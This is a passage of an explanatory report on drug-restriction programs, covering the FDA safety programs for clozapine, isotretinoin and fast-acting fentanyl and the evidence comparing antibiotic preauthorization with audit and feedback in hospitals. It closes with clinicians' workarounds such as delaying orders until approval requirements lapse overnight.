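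The program probably also discouraged treatment, although it is hard to estimate how much. Just under 148,000 Americans received clozapine from outpatient pharmacies in 2023, while between 814,000 and 1.2 million have schizophrenia that resists other drugs. Among veterans with schizophrenia or a related disorder who had attempted suicide, 9% received clozapine, even though it is the only drug approved to reduce suicidal behavior in such patients. Doctors have other reasons to hesitate, because clozapine can cause seizures, heart inflammation and dangerous constipation. Many patients would also dislike the frequent blood tests even if there were no paperwork. But interrupting treatment can also do harm, because stopping clozapine suddenly can bring on a psychotic episode.

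In November 2024, the FDA asked its advisers whether safe use required doctors to document the counts and pharmacies to verify them through the program, and whether the program's training was necessary. They voted no on both questions, 14 to 1 (Healio, 2024). One of the 14, the epidemiologist Sascha Dublin, told the meeting that she hoped for a way to support monitoring without a "punitive and technocratic approach" (Psychiatric News, 2024). The FDA ended the program on June 13, 2025.

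### Isotretinoin and pregnancy tests

Isotretinoin clears severe acne that does not respond to antibiotics. Even brief use during pregnancy can cause miscarriage or severe malformations of the skull, brain and heart. American regulators first tried warnings and education. In the 1990s the manufacturer Roche surveyed 300,000 women on the drug, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that 25% had no initial pregnancy test. A third of those tested started treatment without knowing the result. In 2002, a new program required a negative test before the drug could be supplied. A few years later, a single national system called iPLEDGE replaced that program and several similar ones.

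IPMG's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2023), written by the drug's manufacturers, describes the steps for a patient who can become pregnant. She has a negative pregnancy test, signs consent forms and agrees to use two forms of contraception or abstain from sex. She then waits 30 days. In the first five days of her next menstrual period she has a second test, and her doctor enters the result. She answers questions to show she understands the risk. The pharmacy then requests authorization, which the system grants only if every step is complete. She must collect the drug within seven days of the second test and can receive at most 30 days' supply. The testing, counseling and questions repeat every month.

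The second test clearly catches pregnancies that the first one misses. In its first 16 years, iPLEDGE recorded at least 516 women whose first test was negative and whose second, after the 30-day wait, was positive. None had yet received the drug. The true number may be higher, because doctors did not have to report such cases until December 2021. Some of these women would have avoided the drug without iPLEDGE because a careful doctor would have ordered a second test, but Roche's survey suggests that many doctors were not that careful.

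The later monthly tests are less protective. Blood tests can detect a clozapine patient's falling blood count before an infection starts, but a positive pregnancy test during isotretinoin treatment means that the fetus has already been exposed, so the test can only shorten the exposure. A ten-month period of 2021 had 184 exposed or possibly exposed pregnancies, and the median exposure was 16.5 days in the 124 cases with data. For most of the course, protection depends on contraception, which the pharmacy cannot check.

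In each year since at least 2017, fewer than 1 in 1,000 iPLEDGE patients who could become pregnant and received an authorization have had a reported pregnancy. The manufacturers compare this with Canada, which also asks for two negative pregnancy tests, consent and contraception but has no system to enforce these requirements. A study of four Canadian provinces from 1996 to 2011 estimated 16 to 24 pregnancies per 1,000 women during treatment. The gap is large enough to suggest that enforcement helps, though probably less than the raw figures imply. The periods differ, and iPLEDGE counts only reported pregnancies, so it may miss a woman who stops treatment and tells nobody. The manufacturers also had an interest in showing that their program worked.

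The Hospitalist's *Fetal exposure to isotretinoin still persists ‘at unacceptable levels’* describes the view of Dr. Nagler, a New York University dermatologist, that a program as strict as iPLEDGE should achieve more. It also notes that prescriptions to women who could become pregnant fell significantly after iPLEDGE began. Some women may have chosen another treatment for good reasons, but others may have had to live with severe acne that the drug would have cleared.

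Authorization depends on a working computer system. In December 2021 the contractor behind part of iPLEDGE withdrew at short notice, and the manufacturers moved every account to a new system. The old passwords were encrypted and could not be transferred. Doctors, patients and pharmacists were locked out, and the call center could not cope. FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, a running record of the program, shows that a month later the agency was still negotiating with the manufacturers, who said they could not quickly introduce either of the two temporary fixes it had proposed. A woman who missed her first seven-day window because of the failure had to wait at least 19 days from her last pregnancy test before taking another. Men also needed authorization, although the pregnancy risk did not apply to them.

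Clozapine's monitoring system had broken down a month earlier, and the FDA let pharmacies dispense the drug without the checks. It did not do the same for isotretinoin. The difference is defensible, because a gap in clozapine treatment can cause a psychotic relapse, while acne treatment can usually wait and exposure to isotretinoin during pregnancy cannot be undone. But the agency had to make both decisions after patients had already lost access. A program that restricts supply needs a rule, written in advance, for what pharmacies should do when its system fails.

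### Fast-acting fentanyl and opioid tolerance

Fast-acting fentanyl comes as lozenges, tablets and sprays that the body absorbs through the lining of the mouth or nose. The FDA approved it only for sudden surges of pain in cancer patients who already take opioids around the clock. These patients are opioid-tolerant, meaning their bodies have adapted to a regular dose, such as at least 60 milligrams of morphine a day for a week or more. In anyone else, any dose can slow breathing dangerously.

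A program that began in March 2012 required prescribers and pharmacies to complete training, and patients to enroll and sign an agreement with their doctor. Pharmacies could not supply the drug without that paperwork. But nobody had to prove that the patient was opioid tolerant. The program checked only that people had agreed to the rules, and left doctors to apply them. The original form included the doctor's statement "My patient is opioid tolerant." After manufacturers and some doctors complained that this and a related condition interfered with clinical judgment, the FDA replaced the statement with a weaker one, that the doctor understood the definition of tolerance.

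For *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (2019), Rollman, Heyward and colleagues examined 4,877 pages of documents obtained under freedom of information law. In surveys after the first year, 87% of prescribers knew that the drug was unsafe for patients without tolerance. But insurance claims in the four-year report showed no sufficient record of recent opioid use for 12,916 of 25,322 patients, or 51%. The next year's figures ranged from 34.6% to 55.4%, depending on the product. The surveys were also unreliable, because fewer than one in ten of the prescribers contacted had answered. Even so, 34% of those who answered in the fourth year said they prescribed the drug for long-term pain unrelated to cancer, which was not an approved use.

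The FDA was slow to act on these data. It did not ask for an analysis of insurance claims until August 2015, more than three years after the program started. When the analysis showed that half the patients might be at risk, the agency asked for a more detailed one. The manufacturers could suspend or remove doctors who prescribed to patients without tolerance, but through the fifth year they had reported no such prescriptions and removed nobody. They relied largely on calls to their help line and their own program records, which were unlikely to reveal a patient's other prescriptions. The FDA concluded in December 2017 that the program was failing to meet its overall goal. HHS OIG later found that the agency often finished its reviews of a companion program for long-acting opioids too late for manufacturers to respond before their next report was due. It also noted that the FDA has limited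 power to make companies comply.

The program may still have done some good. In *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program*, Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019) studied 99,601 prescriptions in Medicare's drug plan from 2010 to 2014. They used an interrupted time series, which compares results after a change with the level and trend before it. Prescribing fell by 26.7% when the program began, but about a year later it started to rise again and returned to its former level. The improvement in safety lasted longer. Before the program, about 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. That share fell by 22.5% in relative terms, to somewhat under a quarter, and then continued to decline by about 2% a month. The program did not clearly change the share of prescriptions for patients without cancer, which was 72% over the whole period.

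These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested for tolerance differently. Fleischman and colleagues accepted a sufficient average dose over any of several periods, up to 90 days before the prescription. The manufacturers' analysis required seven continuous days immediately before the prescription, a test that more patients would fail. Both methods may overstate the danger because they rely on insurance claims, which miss drugs that patients buy with cash. *Assessment of Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing of Opioid Analgesics Requiring Prior Opioid Tolerance* (Jeffery, Chaisson and colleagues, 2020) found evidence of tolerance in 64% of new courses of fast-acting fentanyl. The figure was 31% for fentanyl skin patches and 84% for high-dose, long-acting oxycodone, so doctors' habits with each drug probably matter as much as the program. Even by the most favorable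 estimate, a large minority of patients started fast-acting fentanyl, which could stop their breathing, without evidence of tolerance.

Advice without any control over supply seems to achieve little. *Appropriateness of Prescribing Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl in the Emergency Room* describes how officials in Spain's Valencia region tried two rounds of medication reviews and a warning letter. Unapproved use of fast-acting fentanyl fell modestly and then rose again.

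The FDA changed the American safety requirements for these drugs in December 2020. *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines* (FDA, 2024) says that the new rules required prescribers to document the patient's opioid tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and pharmacies to ask about any change each time they dispensed the drug. The FDA also required a patient registry because, it told manufacturers, the existing data were too poor to monitor side effects. There was little time to see how well the new rules worked, because the manufacturers stopped production on September 30, 2024, when fewer than 150 patients were still taking the drugs. The FDA had not asked them to stop. The remaining patients, who may have had few good alternatives for severe pain, had to move to other treatments as supplies ran out.

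### Loosening a condition, or ending it

When the FDA reconsidered the clozapine program, it found that the risk had not changed since 1989, but that clinicians now knew more about it and commonly monitored patients, though less often than recommended (FDA, 2025). The agency ended the restriction because it decided that a warning on the label and ordinary medical practice would now protect patients well enough, and that the program was keeping some of them from treatment. Doctors should still order blood counts on the same schedule, but pharmacies no longer need to see them. A hospital that disagrees could presumably keep the blood count as a condition on its own formulary.

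For isotretinoin, the FDA removed only the parts of the program that seemed to add least. Changes approved in February 2026, which took effect 180 days later, let doctors accept home pregnancy tests once treatment has begun. Tests before the first dose must still take place in a medical setting, where false results are less likely, and detecting a pregnancy at that stage can prevent any exposure. The FDA also abolished the 19-day wait for women who miss their first window. The IPMG document had called the wait essential because it had revealed 12 pregnancies in about five years. Women can now repeat the test at once, so the FDA in effect judged that a fresh test would detect most of the same pregnancies with less delay. For patients who cannot become pregnant, doctors now have to document counseling only at enrollment, rather than every 120 days as the manufacturers had proposed.

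Reform was slow even after the FDA had decided on it. Its advisers met in March 2023, the agency ordered the changes that November, and they came into force in August 2026. Meanwhile, the FDA had to announce that it would not enforce some rules that were still in effect. A program can also outlast its purpose. The one for fast-acting fentanyl will remain in place for as long as the manufacturers keep their approvals, even if nobody sells the drugs.

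Successful monitoring can also look unnecessary, because the harm becomes rare. The clozapine data partly solve this problem. Novartis's registry had recorded both patients' blood counts and the timing of cases, so the company could estimate what would happen if tests stopped after six months. Its model predicted 3.6 cases per 1,000 patient-years, about the same as for sulfasalazine, which doctors could prescribe without mandatory tests. Doctors no longer send their patients' blood counts to a central program, so if testing declines now, the FDA will have to find out from insurance claims, medical records and reports of patients who became ill.

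## Approval before use compared with review afterwards

A hospital that restricts a drug must also decide when to check each prescription. Under preauthorization, the pharmacy releases the drug only after someone has approved the order. Under audit and feedback, the pharmacy releases it straight away, and a reviewer later examines the treatment and advises the doctor, who can usually ignore the advice. Most of the research on the two methods concerns antibiotics, and studies that directly compare them have conflicting results on which reduces antibiotic use more.

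### The two methods step by step

Montefiore's daytime procedure for meropenem is a strict form of preauthorization. The doctor often talks to the specialist before the laboratory has identified the bacteria, so the conversation mainly affects which antibiotic the patient starts on. Under preauthorization alone, nobody has to review the treatment again until the approval expires.

*Impact of a Prospective Audit and Feedback Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* (Morrill, Caffrey and colleagues, 2016) describes an audit at a 119-bed veterans' hospital in Providence, Rhode Island. Each weekday, a pharmacist training in infectious diseases reviewed every active antibiotic order, checking that the patient had a reason for the drug and that the drug, dose, route and length of treatment were right. The pharmacist then took possible changes to an infectious-disease doctor or a senior pharmacist in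 a daily meeting of 15 minutes to an hour. The team usually sent its advice as a note in the patient's electronic record, though a specialist might phone about a complicated case.

In just over a year, the Providence team reviewed 1,049 charts and recommended changes for 37% of the patients. Doctors followed 77% of the 522 recommendations. The most common reason for not following one, in 29% of those cases, was that the ward team had never seen the note. Requiring approval first avoids this problem because the doctor has to talk to the approver to get the drug.

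A guideline summary from Guideline Central lists direct control and a quick response to shortages among the benefits of preauthorization. Audit gives the reviewer more clinical data and more freedom over timing. NEJM Journal Watch adds that preauthorization generally covers only particular drugs, while audit can cover all antibiotic use but comes too late to influence the first choice of drug.

Many hospitals combine the two, as Barnes-Jewish Hospital did with its 24-hour window for starting some restricted antibiotics. Smith and colleagues found that 72% of the orders that stayed within this window met the hospital's criteria, compared with 97% of the orders that infectious-disease specialists started. The window avoids a wait for the first dose but allows short courses that a specialist might have refused.

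### What the Cochrane reviews found

Cochrane, an international organization that combines the results of medical studies, published *Interventions to improve antibiotic prescribing practices for hospital inpatients* (Davey, Brown and colleagues, 2013). The review's main division was between restrictive methods, such as expert approval, compulsory order forms and removing drugs from ward cupboards, and persuasive methods, such as education, reminders, and audit and feedback. It covered 89 studies of 95 interventions, according to SUPPORT Summaries' *What is the effectiveness of interventions to improve antibiotic prescribing practices* (2016).

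Restrictive methods improved prescribing faster than persuasive ones. After one month, the improvement was 32% larger with restriction, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 61%. At six, 12 and 24 months there was little or no difference. For infection or colonization with resistant bacteria or *Clostridioides difficile*, which causes a bowel infection that often follows antibiotic treatment, the improvement was 53% larger with restriction at six months, but the difference had largely gone by 12 months. A plausible explanation is that a rule changes prescribing on the day it starts, while advice takes months to spread. But the same pattern would appear if doctors gradually learned to get round the rules.

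The reviewers rated this evidence as low certainty, so the true effect could well be substantially different. No study had tested the two methods side by side. The review compared hospitals that tried restriction with others that tried persuasion, so differences between the hospitals could explain some of the gap. In Medical Xpress' *Targeting prescribers can reduce excessive use of antibiotics in hospitals* (2013), Peter Davey, the lead researcher, said the results supported restriction when the need was urgent, as in an outbreak, and he called for direct comparisons of the two methods.

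The 2017 update, Cochrane's *Improving how physicians working in hospital settings prescribe antibiotics*, was much larger, covering 221 studies, 58 of them randomized trials. It replaced "persuasion" with "enablement", which means making good prescribing easier through advice or feedback. The table shows the main results for all types of intervention, compared with no intervention. The figures for infections are medians across studies.

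| Outcome | Result | Evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated according to antibiotic policy | Rose from 43% to 58% | 29 trials, 23,394 patients | High |
| Length of antibiotic treatment | Fell by 1.95 days, from 11.0 | 14 trials, 3,318 patients | High |
| Deaths | 11% in both groups | 28 trials, 15,827 patients | Moderate |
| Length of hospital stay | Fell by 1.12 days | 15 trials, 3,834 patients | Moderate |
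| *C. difficile* infections | Fell by 48.6% | 7 studies | Very low |
| Resistant gram-negative bacteria | Fell by 12.9% | 11 studies | Very low |
| Resistant gram-positive bacteria | Fell by 19.3% | 9 studies | Very low |

The first row is strong evidence that hospitals can improve prescribing, but it is less useful for judging preauthorization because those 29 trials mostly tested enablement. The evidence on restriction comes largely from interrupted time series, like the Medicare study of fast-acting fentanyl. When the reviewers analyzed both kinds of study, they found with high certainty that restriction and enablement each improved compliance with antibiotic policies, and that restriction worked better when combined with enablement. Only 13 of the 29 time-series studies of restriction included both. Feedback probably made enablement more effective, but few of the trials included it.

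The review does not support choosing one method and dropping the other, and it cannot show which is better for a hospital that can afford only one. It reports concerns from seven studies about delayed treatment and damaged trust under restriction. The reviewers concluded that more trials are unnecessary to show that these programs reduce unneeded antibiotic use, but that researchers should compare different programs and study the side effects of restriction.

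### A switch to audit in Pennsylvania

*Comparison of Prior Authorization and Prospective Audit with Feedback for Antimicrobial Stewardship* (Mehta, Haynes and colleagues, 2014) was the first direct comparison of the two methods. It covered 55,336 patients at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, over two years before and two years after the hospital changed methods in June 2009. Before the change, the hospital required approval for many antibiotics. Afterwards, it dropped the requirement for several of them, and reviewers instead audited the use of three (cefepime, piperacillin/tazobactam and vancomycin) each weekday.

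They measured use in days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days. A patient who receives one antibiotic for one day adds one day of therapy, and a patient who receives two adds two. Before the change, use of broad-spectrum drugs against gram-negative bacteria, a group that includes *E. coli*, was falling by 4.00 each month. Mehta and colleagues reported the effect of the change as +4.80 a month, which is easy to misread as the new rate of increase. A standard model for an interrupted time series shows what the figure means:

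use in month *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *D* + *d* × *D* × (*t* − *T*)

Here *T* is the month of the change, and *D* is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The old trend is *b*, the immediate jump is *c*, and the change in trend is *d*, so the new trend is *b* + *d*. For the gram-negative drugs, the new trend is −4.00 + 4.80, a rise of 0.80 a month. For all antimicrobials, the old trend was −9.75 and the reported effect was +9.65. If +9.65 is also a change in trend, total use stopped falling and stayed almost flat. That is still a poor result for audit, but milder than "an increase of 9.65 a month" suggests.

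Jenkins (2015), in *Prior Authorization versus Prospective Audit with Provider Feedback*, checks the result against drugs that still needed approval. Use of other broad-spectrum drugs against gram-negative bacteria did not change significantly, which supports the view that lifting the approval requirement caused the rise. But use of antifungals also turned upward, even though doctors still needed approval for them, so something else, such as a change in the patients or in prescribing habits, may have contributed. The trend in length of stay also worsened, and its cause is uncertain for the same reason.

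### Trials in Baltimore and North Carolina

Researchers at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore got the opposite result. They assigned two medical teams to preauthorization and two to audit for four months, then switched each team to the other method for another four. This let them compare each team's results under both methods. Because both methods were in use during the same months, an outside event would have affected both. About 2,700 patients were admitted under each method, and a little over a quarter of them received antibiotics.

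Antibiotic use fell on the teams that began with audit, then leveled off when they switched to preauthorization. On the other two teams, use stayed about the same under preauthorization and fell after they switched to audit. Patients on antibiotics had a median of eight days of therapy under preauthorization and six under audit.

In the trial, at least two clinicians trained in infectious diseases also judged whether treatment followed the hospital's guidelines. On the first day, 34% of treatments under preauthorization broke the guidelines, compared with 57% under audit. By the third day, preauthorization had the higher rate, at 41% compared with 36%. Preauthorization improved the first choice of drug, but a reasonable first choice can become wrong once test results show that the patient needs a narrower drug or none at all. The first day should matter most to a hospital that restricts a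 drug because even one dose may be toxic, while total days of treatment should matter more to one trying to limit resistance.

*Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals* (Anderson, Watson and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar comparison planned for four community hospitals in North Carolina. None of the hospitals would accept strict preauthorization, largely because their leaders believed that doctors did not want restrictions. The researchers settled for a weaker version, in which the first dose needed no approval and a pharmacist reviewed the order afterwards. Each hospital used this version for six months and, for another six, an audit after about 72 hours of treatment. Both methods covered vancomycin, piperacillin/tazobactam and carbapenems, the class that includes meropenem.

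Pharmacists judged 41% of the prescriptions inappropriate at the later audit, but only 20% at the earlier check. Laboratory cultures were available for 53% of patients at the audit and 28% at the earlier check, which probably explains part of the difference. Pharmacists also recommended stopping or narrowing treatment more than twice as often during the audit. However, doctors followed the advice in full in 54% of cases at the audit, compared with 64% at the earlier check.

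Anderson and colleagues found that total antibiotic use fell by 40 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days under audit, compared with the same months a year earlier, but did not fall under the weaker form of preauthorization. Use during the two periods was almost identical, at 925 under audit and 931 under preauthorization. The changes differed because use in the earlier year was 965 in the months matched to the audit and 927 in those matched to preauthorization. The trial is better evidence that small hospitals can run an audit than that audit reduces use more than preauthorization does.

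In a randomized trial in 15 community hospitals, use fell most in the hospitals that combined audit with strict preauthorization by specialists. This agrees with the Cochrane finding that the methods work better together.

### Fines in a Chinese children's hospital

Audits can be mandatory. A Chinese children's hospital introduced preauthorization in May 2011 and added an audit with financial penalties that October, according to *Effect of Financially Punished Audit and Feedback in a Pediatric Setting*. *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children*, a review covering the same hospital, reports that outpatient antibiotic prescriptions did not fall significantly under preauthorization alone but fell 59.4% after the fines began.

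The size of that fall is weak evidence of what ordinary audit would achieve, because doctors in an ordinary audit lose nothing by ignoring the advice. Preauthorization also had only five months to show an effect. The hospital was seeking international accreditation throughout, and China's national antibiotic rules took effect during the second stage. The study had no comparison hospital, so it could not separate the effect of the fines from the effects of accreditation and the national rules.

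### Hospitals that stopped requiring approval

If preauthorization reduces antibiotic use, use should rise when a hospital abandons it. Calgary's hospitals abandoned it in May 2022 because a new electronic record and standard rules for the province of Alberta did not provide for it. *Assessing the impact of discontinuation of formulary prior authorization on antibiotic prescribing* (Zeggil, Nickonchuk and colleagues, 2024) covers the use of five restricted antibiotics for two years before the change and about nine months after it. Linezolid use began to rise, while use of imipenem and daptomycin fell. None of these changes remained statistically significant once the researchers accounted for cefepime use in Calgary and antibiotic use in Edmonton, where hospitals had not required approval.

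This is evidence against a large rebound, but it does not rule out a small one. The period after the change was short, and combined use of the restricted drugs drifted upward. The researchers measured use by counting stock moved from pharmacies to wards, so they could not tell whether doctors were choosing the right patients. In early 2023, pharmacists audited 133 patients on these drugs and recommended changes for only 13. That suggests little misuse, although the audit excluded patients in intensive care and those already seeing an infectious-disease specialist.

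By contrast, a Korean hospital ended its antibiotic program, which had mainly restricted certain drugs, in February 2018. Jang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Discontinuation of Antimicrobial Stewardship Programs on the Antibiotic Usage Pattern*, found that use of antibiotics for highly resistant bacteria immediately jumped by 41 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days on general wards, and then kept rising. The jump in intensive care was larger, but its size is uncertain because Jang and colleagues gave it as 151 in a conference abstract, while Zeggil and colleagues quote 391 from the full paper.

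In the Korean intensive care unit, use of broad-spectrum antibiotics fell sharply at the same time, possibly because doctors switched to the stronger drugs that had just become freely available. A study would have exaggerated the overall increase if it had counted only the strongest drugs, and would have reported a success if it had counted only the broad-spectrum group. Counting only some drugs can also make a restriction look better than it is. *Antimicrobial Stewardship Programs in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Restrepo-Arbeláez, Garcia-Betancur and colleagues, 2023) describes a Brazilian hospital that restricted 13 antimicrobials. Use of those drugs did not fall significantly, and total antibiotic use rose.

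At Asan Medical Center in Seoul, a national medical strike interrupted preauthorization for carbapenems in early 2024, and use rose. The hospital introduced an audit that December and strengthened it in January 2025 with ward rounds and repeated advice. Son, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Augmented Prospective Audit and Feedback in Reducing Carbapenem Use*, report that use then fell by about seven days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days each month. When doctors had not followed the first advice, they stopped or changed the drug within a week for 6 of 24 patients under the ordinary audit and 31 of 53 under the strengthened one.

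Persistence seems to have helped, but the estimated trend is based on only three months of data. The strike may also have changed which patients came to the hospital and which doctors treated them, so it is hard to know how much of the earlier rise came from losing preauthorization.

The benefits of audit can disappear too. When researchers stopped giving feedback to pediatricians' offices in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, prescribing returned to its previous level, according to *Antimicrobial tele-stewardship strategies and their application to the rural outpatient setting*. *Positive effects of audit and feedback on antimicrobial use in hospitalized patients* (Engel-Dettmers, Al Naiemi and colleagues, 2024) found that an audit in a Dutch hospital's urology wards helped only the patients whose treatment the reviewers examined. These two studies suggest that what doctors learn from an audit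 may not last or carry over to the next patient, which weakens the argument that audit teaches them to prescribe better.

### Who does the checking, and how much of it

Studies disagree partly because they differed in how much checking took place. In North Carolina, pharmacists reviewed prescriptions for only 31% of eligible patients, even though a research grant paid for their time. They had other duties and spent 5 to 19 hours a week on the reviews, depending on the hospital. The figures for total use therefore include many patients whose prescriptions nobody reviewed.

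Preauthorization can be just as weakly applied in practice. *Improving Adherence to an Antibiotic Pre-Authorization Protocol* (Sutton, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff at a Massachusetts community hospital followed the protocol only 23.8% of the time before a project to improve adherence. A study that recorded only whether the hospital had preauthorization would have counted it as restrictive.

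The adviser's standing and training may also matter. *How does the antimicrobial stewardship provider role affect prospective audit and feedback* (Hammond, Kabbani and colleagues, 2024) reports that doctors at a Canadian hospital fully accepted the advice on 82% of 731 restricted prescriptions, and were more likely to accept it when a physician had done the audit. The North Carolina pharmacists received an average of 2.7 hours of training for the trial. Only two of the four hospitals had an infectious-disease physician available for consultation, and at one of those the physician was available only one day a week. These differences could easily outweigh the effect of when a prescription is checked.

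*Strategies, personnel, and diversity of pediatric antimicrobial stewardship programs* (Manice, Plattner and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2023 survey of American children's hospitals, to which 62 programs responded. Of the 60 that named their main strategy, 32 relied mainly on audit, 25 on a hybrid of audit and preauthorization, and three on preauthorization. But 79% of all the programs required approval for at least some drugs. Among the mainly audit-based programs that used any preauthorization, 86% required it for carbapenems. Hospitals seem to keep approval for the drugs they most want to protect and use audit for a wider range.

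Of the programs that used preauthorization, 61% let doctors start a restricted drug overnight and get approval later to continue it. This avoids keeping a specialist on call all night, but it turns the approval into an early review of a drug the patient has already started.

Fifty-eight percent of programs reported too little staffing support. Programs that considered their staffing adequate had a median of 0.0074 full-time posts per bed, or about 2.2 for a 300-bed hospital, compared with the equivalent of 1.4 for the others. Manice and colleagues did not measure whether better-staffed programs had better results, so these figures reflect program leaders' preferences more than patients' needs.

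Audit is also more common than preauthorization in Japan. *Antimicrobial stewardship implementation before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Elshenawy, Umaru et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 59% of hospitals audited broad-spectrum antibiotics and only 10% required approval. But 95% required doctors to notify the hospital when they used one. Notification takes less work than either method and leaves a record that a reviewer can use later.

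### Fewer antibiotics and healthier patients

Most of these studies are too small or too short to show whether patients did better. At a university hospital in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, pharmacists added an audit to existing formulary restrictions in February 2024. *Prospective Audit and Feedback of Targeted Antimicrobials Use* (Gulam, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 patients from the six months after the audit began with 237 from the six months before. Doctors accepted 76% of the audit recommendations. Use of the targeted antibiotics fell by 22.5%, and the median hospital stay fell from four days to three. Use of ciprofloxacin, which the audit did not cover, rose.

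Deaths within 30 days were 0.8% and 0.4%, or about two patients and one. These numbers do not suggest that the audit was harmful, but they are too small to show that it was safe. Readmissions within 30 days fell from 11.4% to 7.3% after the audit began, but chance could explain the difference. The hospital could also have missed later problems, because many patients were foreign workers who may have gone home for further treatment. The restrictions stayed in place throughout, so the study tests the effect of adding audit to them and cannot show which method is better.

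The Providence hospital had longer records and more measures. Use of broad-spectrum antibiotics fell by 11.3% after the audit began, and the median stay fell from five days to four, although the trend in carbapenem use turned upward. Deaths, resistance and *C. difficile* infections did not clearly change, but Morrill and colleagues looked at resistance for only one year, which may be too soon to see an effect. *Antimicrobial Stewardship in the Hospital Setting* describes a similar result on a larger scale. In six observational studies of more than 14,000 intensive care patients, audit reduced antibiotic use, with no difference in deaths.

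No change in deaths is a good result for a program that aims to save antibiotics for future patients, because it suggests that the program does not harm today's patients. The Cochrane review's finding on deaths is the best evidence for this, although the review covers many kinds of program and does not show that strict preauthorization is equally safe. In the 2013 review, readmissions were 26% higher with programs meant to reduce antibiotic use than with usual care, but this figure came from only five studies, and SUPPORT Summaries rates the evidence as very low certainty.

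Some studies report fewer deaths among patients when an antibiotic team advises on their treatment. Restrepo-Arbeláez and colleagues describe 142 Brazilian patients with carbapenem-resistant bloodstream infections. Within 14 days, 25.8% of the patients who had the team's advice had died, compared with 44.7% of the others. The difference remained after adjustment for septic shock. But the sickest patients may die before a team can reach them, which would lower the death rate in the advised group whether or not the advice helped.

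### When a randomized trial finds no effect

A simple before-and-after study can show that antibiotic use changed, but not why. The Ajman study, for example, compared August to January with February to July, so seasonal differences in infections could have affected the results. An interrupted time series with enough months of data can account for an existing steady trend, but it cannot rule out the effect of another event at the moment of the change, such as a strike or a new computer system. A comparison group helps if the same event would have affected it too, and random assignment gives stronger protection.

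*Prospective Audit and Feedback by Antibiotic Stewardship Teams to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (Livorsi, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of audits of the antibiotics that patients take home from the hospital. Several nonrandomized studies had found that these audits improved prescribing. Ten American hospitals began with their usual practice, then introduced the audit in random order, one every two weeks. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, lets researchers compare hospitals that have started the audit with hospitals that have not.

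Across 21,842 admissions, the audit made no clear difference to the share of patients who went home with antibiotics, which was 21.9% before the audit and 21.8% during it. The average course after discharge was 7.1 days before the audit and 7.6 days during it, with almost no difference after statistical adjustment. Yet the audit teams believed that doctors had accepted 90% of their 1,578 recommendations. Acceptance rates are therefore a poor substitute for measuring what patients receive.

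The audit may have been too small to change the totals, because the average hospital gave feedback on only five patients a week. Eight of the ten hospitals also already audited antibiotics during the hospital stay, which left less to correct. In the records of selected patients with uncomplicated infections, the researchers found that more patients received the right drug for the right length of time after the audit began.

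## Workarounds and side effects of restriction

Studies of approval and audit mostly count how much of a restricted drug patients received. Those counts don't show how doctors obtained the drug or what happened to patients whose doctors had to wait for it. Hospital staff have found several workarounds, which are ways to obtain a restricted drug that defeat a rule's purpose, either by avoiding the rule or by following only its wording. Some workarounds are deliberate evasion, while others are reasonable responses when a patient is sick in the middle of the night and a form is missing. The two can look the same in the pharmacy's records.

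### Waiting until 10 p.m.

If a hospital stops requiring approval at 10 p.m., a doctor who expects a refusal at 9:30 can wait half an hour and order the drug anyway. LaRosa, Fishman and colleagues called this "stealth dosing" in *Evaluation of Antimicrobial Therapy Orders Circumventing an Antimicrobial Stewardship Program* (2007). They looked for it at an academic medical center where doctors needed approval between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m.

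Restricted drugs made up 57.0% of the antimicrobial orders placed between 10:00 and 10:59 p.m., compared with 49.9% at other times. The extra restricted orders accounted for about one in eight of that hour's restricted orders if they replaced orders for unrestricted drugs, or about one in four if they were in addition to the usual number of unrestricted orders.

The researchers also checked which treatments continued the next day, when the approval program had resumed. Among surgical patients, 60.0% of those with orders placed in the hour after 10 p.m. stayed on the drug, compared with 98.1% of those with orders placed in the hour before. Among other patients, the figures were 70.8% and 84.2%. LaRosa and colleagues concluded that doctors were waiting to avoid the call, and that the late orders were more likely to be unnecessary or against guidelines.

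The next-day figures are weak evidence that doctors waited. Orders from before 10 p.m. had already passed the program's check, so the program would naturally let most of them continue. A smaller share of later orders would continue even if no doctor had waited, because nobody had screened them. The jump in restricted orders is better evidence, because the comparison also covered the rest of the night, when doctors did not need approval either. But some of the doctors who ordered at 10:15 must have had patients who had just become ill.

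A doctor may also put off ordering a drug to avoid an unpleasant approval call, not just because they expect a refusal. According to *Despite prior-approval requirements of hospitals for certain antimicrobials*, a summary of the research, some doctors find approval programs inconvenient, stressful and time-consuming. When a doctor has a good case for the drug, putting off the order needlessly delays the patient's treatment.

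A hospital can require approval at all hours so that prescribers cannot avoid it by waiting until night, or it can allow only a dose or two overnight without approval. Montefiore Medical Center does each for different drugs. Under the overnight limit, prescribers can still wait, but they gain less by doing so. In the hospital that LaRosa and colleagues studied, 40% of the late surgical orders did not continue the next day, although some may have been intended as single doses.

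Hospitals can also check for missing approvals without warning the wards. In *Stealth Stewardship*, Kim, Greenfield and colleagues (2023) reviewed pharmacy orders at Virginia Commonwealth University's hospital, which had required approval since 2000. The review covered adults who had received at least one dose of selected restricted drugs over three months of 2022. An unannounced check catches orders that skipped the approval process, but it would miss an order that was approved based on wrong information.

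### Wrong facts on the telephone

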